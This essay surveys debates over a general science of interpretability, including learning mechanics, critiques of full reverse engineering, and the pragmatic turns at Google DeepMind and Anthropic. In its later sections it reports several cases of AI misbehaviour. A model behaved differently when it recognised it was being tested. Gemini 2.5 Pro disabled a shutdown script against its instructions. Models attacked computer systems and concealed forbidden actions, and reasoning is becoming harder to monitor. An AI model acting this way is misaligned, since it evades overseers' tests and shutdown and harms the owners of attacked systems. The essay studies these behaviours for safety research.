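A periodic table of features would be one part of a general science of interpretability. Researchers disagree about whether such a science is possible, and also about whether it is worth pursuing now. They can easily talk past each other, because a general science might provide any of several things:

- laws of learning, which would predict what a network learns from its architecture, data and training procedure;
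- a universal method, which would explain any trained network, much as one machine can read the DNA of any species;
- shared standards for what counts as an explanation and what evidence it needs, even if each network required its own investigation.

Researchers could achieve any of these without the others. Geneticists can sequence a species without laws that predict its genome, and a theory might predict how many features a network stores without helping researchers identify them.

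### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that laws of learning are already emerging. They call their proposed theory learning mechanics because it would describe how weights change during training, much as classical mechanics describes how objects move. They describe mechanistic interpretability as an attempt at a biology of deep learning, and think learning mechanics should become its physics.

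One of their examples concerns the learning rate η, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Suppose a weight is a distance x from its best value and the loss there is ½sx², where s is the sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss curves. The slope of the loss is sx, so one step of gradient descent changes the distance to

x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

If η is 0.1 and s is 15, each step multiplies the weight's distance from its best value by −0.5, so the weight settles there. If s is 25, each step multiplies the distance by −1.5, so the weight overshoots further every time. The boundary is s = 2/η, which is 20 here. In real networks, the sharpness often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near it, because the oscillations that begin there push the weights towards flatter regions. Theorists can explain fairly precisely why the sharpness stops rising,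 but not yet why it rises in realistic networks.

Other regularities concern what a network represents. By the end of training, an image classifier's last hidden layer places all the examples of a class close to a single point, and these points are equally far apart. With three classes, they form an equilateral triangle. This pattern, known as neural collapse, is the same whether the classes are animals or digits. It is therefore a general law, but for the same reason it doesn't explain how the network recognises a particular class, such as dogs.

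The neural feature ansatz comes closer to what interpretability researchers want to know. It relates a network's first-layer weights, W₁, to the way its output depends on its input:

W₁ᵀW₁ ≈ c × average of g gᵀ

Here c is a constant and g lists how sensitive the output is to each entry of the input. If the input has two entries and the output depends only on the first, the second entry of g is always zero, and the formula predicts that the first layer will use only the first input entry. The formula is inexact, and theorists have only partly explained it, but it often predicts the main directions in the first layer's weights very well.

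Some of this theory is already useful to engineers. In a network set up the usual way, the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider. By studying infinitely wide networks, theorists found a way to rescale the settings so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same. Engineers can therefore tune the learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one.

All these laws describe averages and other summary quantities, and Simon and colleagues deliberately prefer accurate average-case predictions to worst-case guarantees. That is sensible for choosing a learning rate, but less helpful for finding out whether a model has one rare and dangerous behaviour, which may barely affect any average.

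### Assumptions that need a theory

Learning mechanics could still help interpretability by explaining when its assumptions hold. Simon and colleagues single out four that need a theory:

- Linear representation: the network stores each feature as a direction in activation space.
- Locality: a behaviour depends mainly on a limited part of the network, which researchers can study without the rest.
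- Sparsity: only a few of the network's many features or parts matter for any one input.
- Compositionality: the network builds complicated results out of simpler ones, so someone who understands the pieces and their connections can understand the whole.

Each of these works well in some cases and badly in others. Steering and linear probes often succeed, but small recurrent networks can store sequences nonlinearly. Six neurons account for most of the choice of a word after "an", whereas nearly a third of one model's attention heads had a role in simple logical reasoning. An induction head and the earlier head it relies on are a clear case of composition. Backup heads make composition harder to study, because a part's role can change when another part fails.

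Researchers mostly discover which case they are in by trial and error. A theory would let them predict this. In the toy model of superposition, for example, arranging three features as a triangle in two dimensions reduces error only when each feature is active less than a third of the time. To apply such a rule to a language model, researchers would need to know what its features are and how often they occur.

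Simon and colleagues argue that complicated systems can obey simple laws, so such a theory is possible even though architecture, data and training interact in complicated ways. A useful theory leaves out most of the detail. Turbulent flow, for example, is extremely hard to calculate, but engineers can predict whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent from a single number, the Reynolds number, which depends on the pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity.

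Simon and colleagues also argue that a theory of learning doesn't first require a theory of everything networks learn about, because very different kinds of data share statistical patterns. In many languages, for example, word frequencies follow the same power law. Simon and colleagues point to similarities between trained networks (universality) as well, but acknowledge that the apparent convergence depends on how researchers measure it.

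These are good reasons to expect laws of some kind, but they don't show that the laws will cover the details interpretability researchers study. We can predict turbulence from the Reynolds number, but not where each eddy will form, and asking whether a model has a hidden goal may be more like asking about one eddy.

### The case for full understanding

Sharkey and colleagues describe a form of reverse engineering that would be a universal method. Their review lists the obstacles at each step, from finding the right parts of a network to checking a proposed explanation. Its contributors came from different camps. They included Eric Michaud, who later worked on learning mechanics, and Neel Nanda and Jack Lindsey, who have since turned their teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic towards more immediate problems.

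In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI systems with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be unacceptable to deploy them without understanding how they work. The essay compares the eventual goal of interpretability to a brain scan that could reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

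The need for such a scan is not evidence that anyone can build it. Urgency can count against the ambitious programme, since a team with only two years may do better to improve tools that already work. A scan that detects most problems also requires much less than a complete account of the network, just as doctors can find tumours without knowing what each brain cell does.

### Whether a short explanation exists

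Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott reject the idea of a complete mechanistic account in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large AI models are complex systems, whose behaviour arises from so many interacting parts that listing the parts explains little. A full explanation would have to compress about a terabyte of weights into something a person can grasp, and such an explanation may not exist.

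A long book contains about a million characters, or one megabyte, so a book-length account of a one-terabyte model would be one-millionth of the model's size. Lillicrap and Kording had raised a similar doubt in 2019.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. They cite the study of Chinchilla, in which months of work produced only a partial explanation of how the model answers multiple-choice questions, and Google DeepMind's decision in early 2025 to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They recommend working from the top down instead, by identifying patterns across many activations that correspond to properties such as honesty and using those patterns to monitor or control the model.

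Defenders of mechanistic work can reply that nobody needs to read an explanation of the whole model at once. Researchers could explain one behaviour at a time, or store a long explanation in a database and have AI systems search it. AI agents already write and test descriptions of neurons, which is a step towards this. Some behaviours, such as modular addition and subject-verb agreement, can also be explained briefly.

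But those are unusually regular tasks. The Alignment Research Center could not fully explain a network with only 432 parameters, so even a small network can be hard to explain briefly. Explaining selected behaviours also doesn't show whether the model has others that nobody has thought to look for. The critics have a strong case against a short explanation of everything a large model does, but a much weaker one against mechanistic explanations in general. The 2026 findings about interpretable neurons don't settle the dispute, because it depends on how the neurons work together.

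### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

According to Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Nanda in September 2025, Nanda had concluded that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. In December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the previous year their Google DeepMind team had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. The team now works directly on problems it considers critical to a good outcome from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

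Before the change, several members of the team had produced some of the best evidence for the older approach. Nanda had led the work on modular addition, and Bilal Chughtai had led the study of networks that learn the operations of other mathematical groups.

Google DeepMind's team gives three main reasons. More capable models now let researchers study questions that used to be hypothetical. Progress on the ambitious programme, by the team and others, had been disappointing. And most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models reasoning at length and acting as agents in complex environments.

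The team's leading example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in the usual alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but only because it had become better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that the direction came from the difference in activations between prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". The method did not require an explanation of how the model recognises a test.

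The rate in normal use may differ from 8%, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested and may have changed other behaviour too. It still showed that the 0% was misleading, which was the more important finding for an audit.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is a better test of the old strategy, because the team had put a lot of work into them. For much of 2024, it tried to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer latents. It later decided that this had taught it little, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would make possible. It learned more by testing specific predictions. For example, the team had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable latents to outperform an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. SAEs were good at suggesting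 things nobody had thought to look for, but probes and steering did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

The team therefore recommends trying the simplest methods first and choosing a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks a more distant goal. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems when it was told that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, without needing access to its activations, and found that the behavior came from confusion over which instruction mattered more. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

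*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a badly chosen benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

The team still recommends basic science driven by curiosity, preferably on realistic models and for a limited time. It aims to know within about two weeks whether an idea is promising. Members disagree about how much undirected research there should be, but agree that part of the field should do it. They claim that the next researcher to enter the field would usually do more good working on something other than ambitious reverse engineering, but not that such work is useless or should stop.

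### Anthropic's change of strategy

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. It had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now gives more attention to research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main practical goals are to detect misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour.

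One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This limits what we can conclude from the Gemini example, where reading the model's reasoning was enough because it revealed the confusion. If later models write down less of their reasoning, researchers will more often have to examine activations.

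Another reason is the demand for investigations. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey notes that investigating such cases often means finding out what the model was "thinking" or which part of its situation led it to act, and interpretability can help with both.

The team still does basic science on how models think and how training generalises to new situations, but it no longer assumes that every explanation must start from the smallest parts. For example, the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 describe activations without identifying the neurons or heads that produced them. Anthropic also supports research at the level of neurons, including the work on neurons as safety tools that Jasmine Shone did with Dunlap as part of the Anthropic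 Fellows Program.

### Objections to the pragmatic approach

In a comment on the online version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that important discoveries seldom begin with a plan for how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, especially before they had developed them. Someone who considers only plans that might prove useful within ten years may never attempt this kind of work.

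Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from more modest steps. The team itself answers that undirected research may well produce the biggest discoveries, but that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. Neither side offers numbers, and famous examples can't settle the question because people forget the theorists whose curiosity led nowhere.

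*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the pragmatic approach makes interpretability researchers compete with methods that don't require the extra work of studying a model's internals. The work that scores better then survives, even if it doesn't improve anyone's understanding. The essay considers natural language autoencoders a failure by both standards, because they can describe thoughts the model doesn't have and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence.

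The criticism fits some tasks better than others. If the only goal is to flag harmful prompts, a more accurate black box is the better choice. But a proxy task can also test understanding directly. In one experiment that the Google DeepMind team cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal had to find it.

testingthewaters suggests another test that both sides could accept, which is whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. The suggested test cases include jailbreaks, random text and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Success on these would be useful for safety, and it would also show that the explanation holds outside the examples that produced it.

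### What an explanation should explain

Part of the dispute is older than mechanistic interpretability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. A model might be interpretable because a person can work through the whole calculation, because each part has a meaning, or because people understand how the training procedure behaves. A model can meet one of these criteria but not another. For example, each term in a linear formula with 10,000 terms may have a meaning, but nobody can work through the whole formula in their head.

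Current research still mixes these meanings. Learning mechanics seeks to understand the training procedure, while neuron labeling assigns a meaning to each part. A method that does well in one sense can do badly in another, so a claim that large models are or aren't interpretable means little until someone specifies the sense.

Iwan Williams and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that philosophers should help clarify such concepts as part of the research, and not only comment on the results. One contribution is the distinction between levels of explanation, which the neuroscientist David Marr made well known. GPT-2 small's way of choosing between "Mary" and "John" has at least three correct descriptions:

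| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Task | Name the person who is mentioned only once |
| Algorithm | Detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other |
| Mechanism | 26 attention heads in seven classes |

None of these levels replaces the others. The description of the task predicts the right answer, the algorithm predicts that repeating both names will cause mistakes, and the mechanism predicts what happens when someone ablates a head. Some apparent disagreements between researchers may only be about the level of description. The dispute over whether the "clock" and "pizza" networks use the same method for modular addition is partly about this.

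Other disagreements remain even when the level is clear. Joshi and colleagues want claims to go no further than the causal evidence behind them. This standard is necessary because there are mathematical limits on identifying a single explanation.

CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, goes further and argues that the field has no clear account of what a computation in a neural network is. The essay began from the idea that training selects circuits somewhat as evolution selects organisms. But what this idea predicts depends on what counts as a circuit, and the obvious definitions don't seem consistent. The essay proposes working backwards, by looking for parts of the network that training preserves or removes together. If that worked, a theory of learning would help define the units that interpretability researchers try to describe.

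A practical researcher could object that sciences often make progress before settling their definitions. Simon and colleagues point out that engineers built steam engines before physicists developed thermodynamics. But an engineer could see whether a steam engine ran, whereas an explanation of a network can look successful and be wrong, as happened when SAEs scored well on random networks. Researchers can postpone the definitions more safely when they have an independent test of success, such as finding a hidden goal that someone else planted in the model.

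### Disagreements about facts and about goals

Much of this disagreement is factual, and experiments could make progress on it. Researchers can measure how quickly circuits grow as tasks become less regular, and test whether explanations derived from ordinary text still hold for jailbreaks. They can also compare monitors that use activations with monitors that use only the output, and check whether laws of learning can be used to predict anything about particular features. Hendrycks and Hiscott would have to revise their view if researchers found short, accurate explanations of varied behaviour in large models. If explanations instead kept growing almost as fast as the models, defenders of full reverse engineering would have to revise theirs.

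Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same results, because people want different things from interpretability. A scientist studying how language models represent grammar can value an explanation even if it doesn't help make models safer. A company deciding whether to release a model may need only a warning that a test result is unreliable. Someone who wants a guarantee that a model will never deceive its users needs far more than either. The same evidence about SAEs can therefore look like partial success to the scientist and failure to the person who wants a guarantee.

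The choice between basic research and practical work also depends on how soon AI will become dangerous. Suppose basic research has a 20% chance of producing a reliable way to detect deception but takes ten years, while practical work is certain to provide a tenth of the same benefit within a year. If there is a 90% chance that results in ten years will come in time, basic research is worth 0.9 × 20%, or 18% of the full benefit, and practical work is worth 10%. If that chance is only 10%, basic research is worth 2%, less than practical work. Researchers who agree about neurons, circuits and probes may still choose opposite strategies if they disagree about how much time is left.
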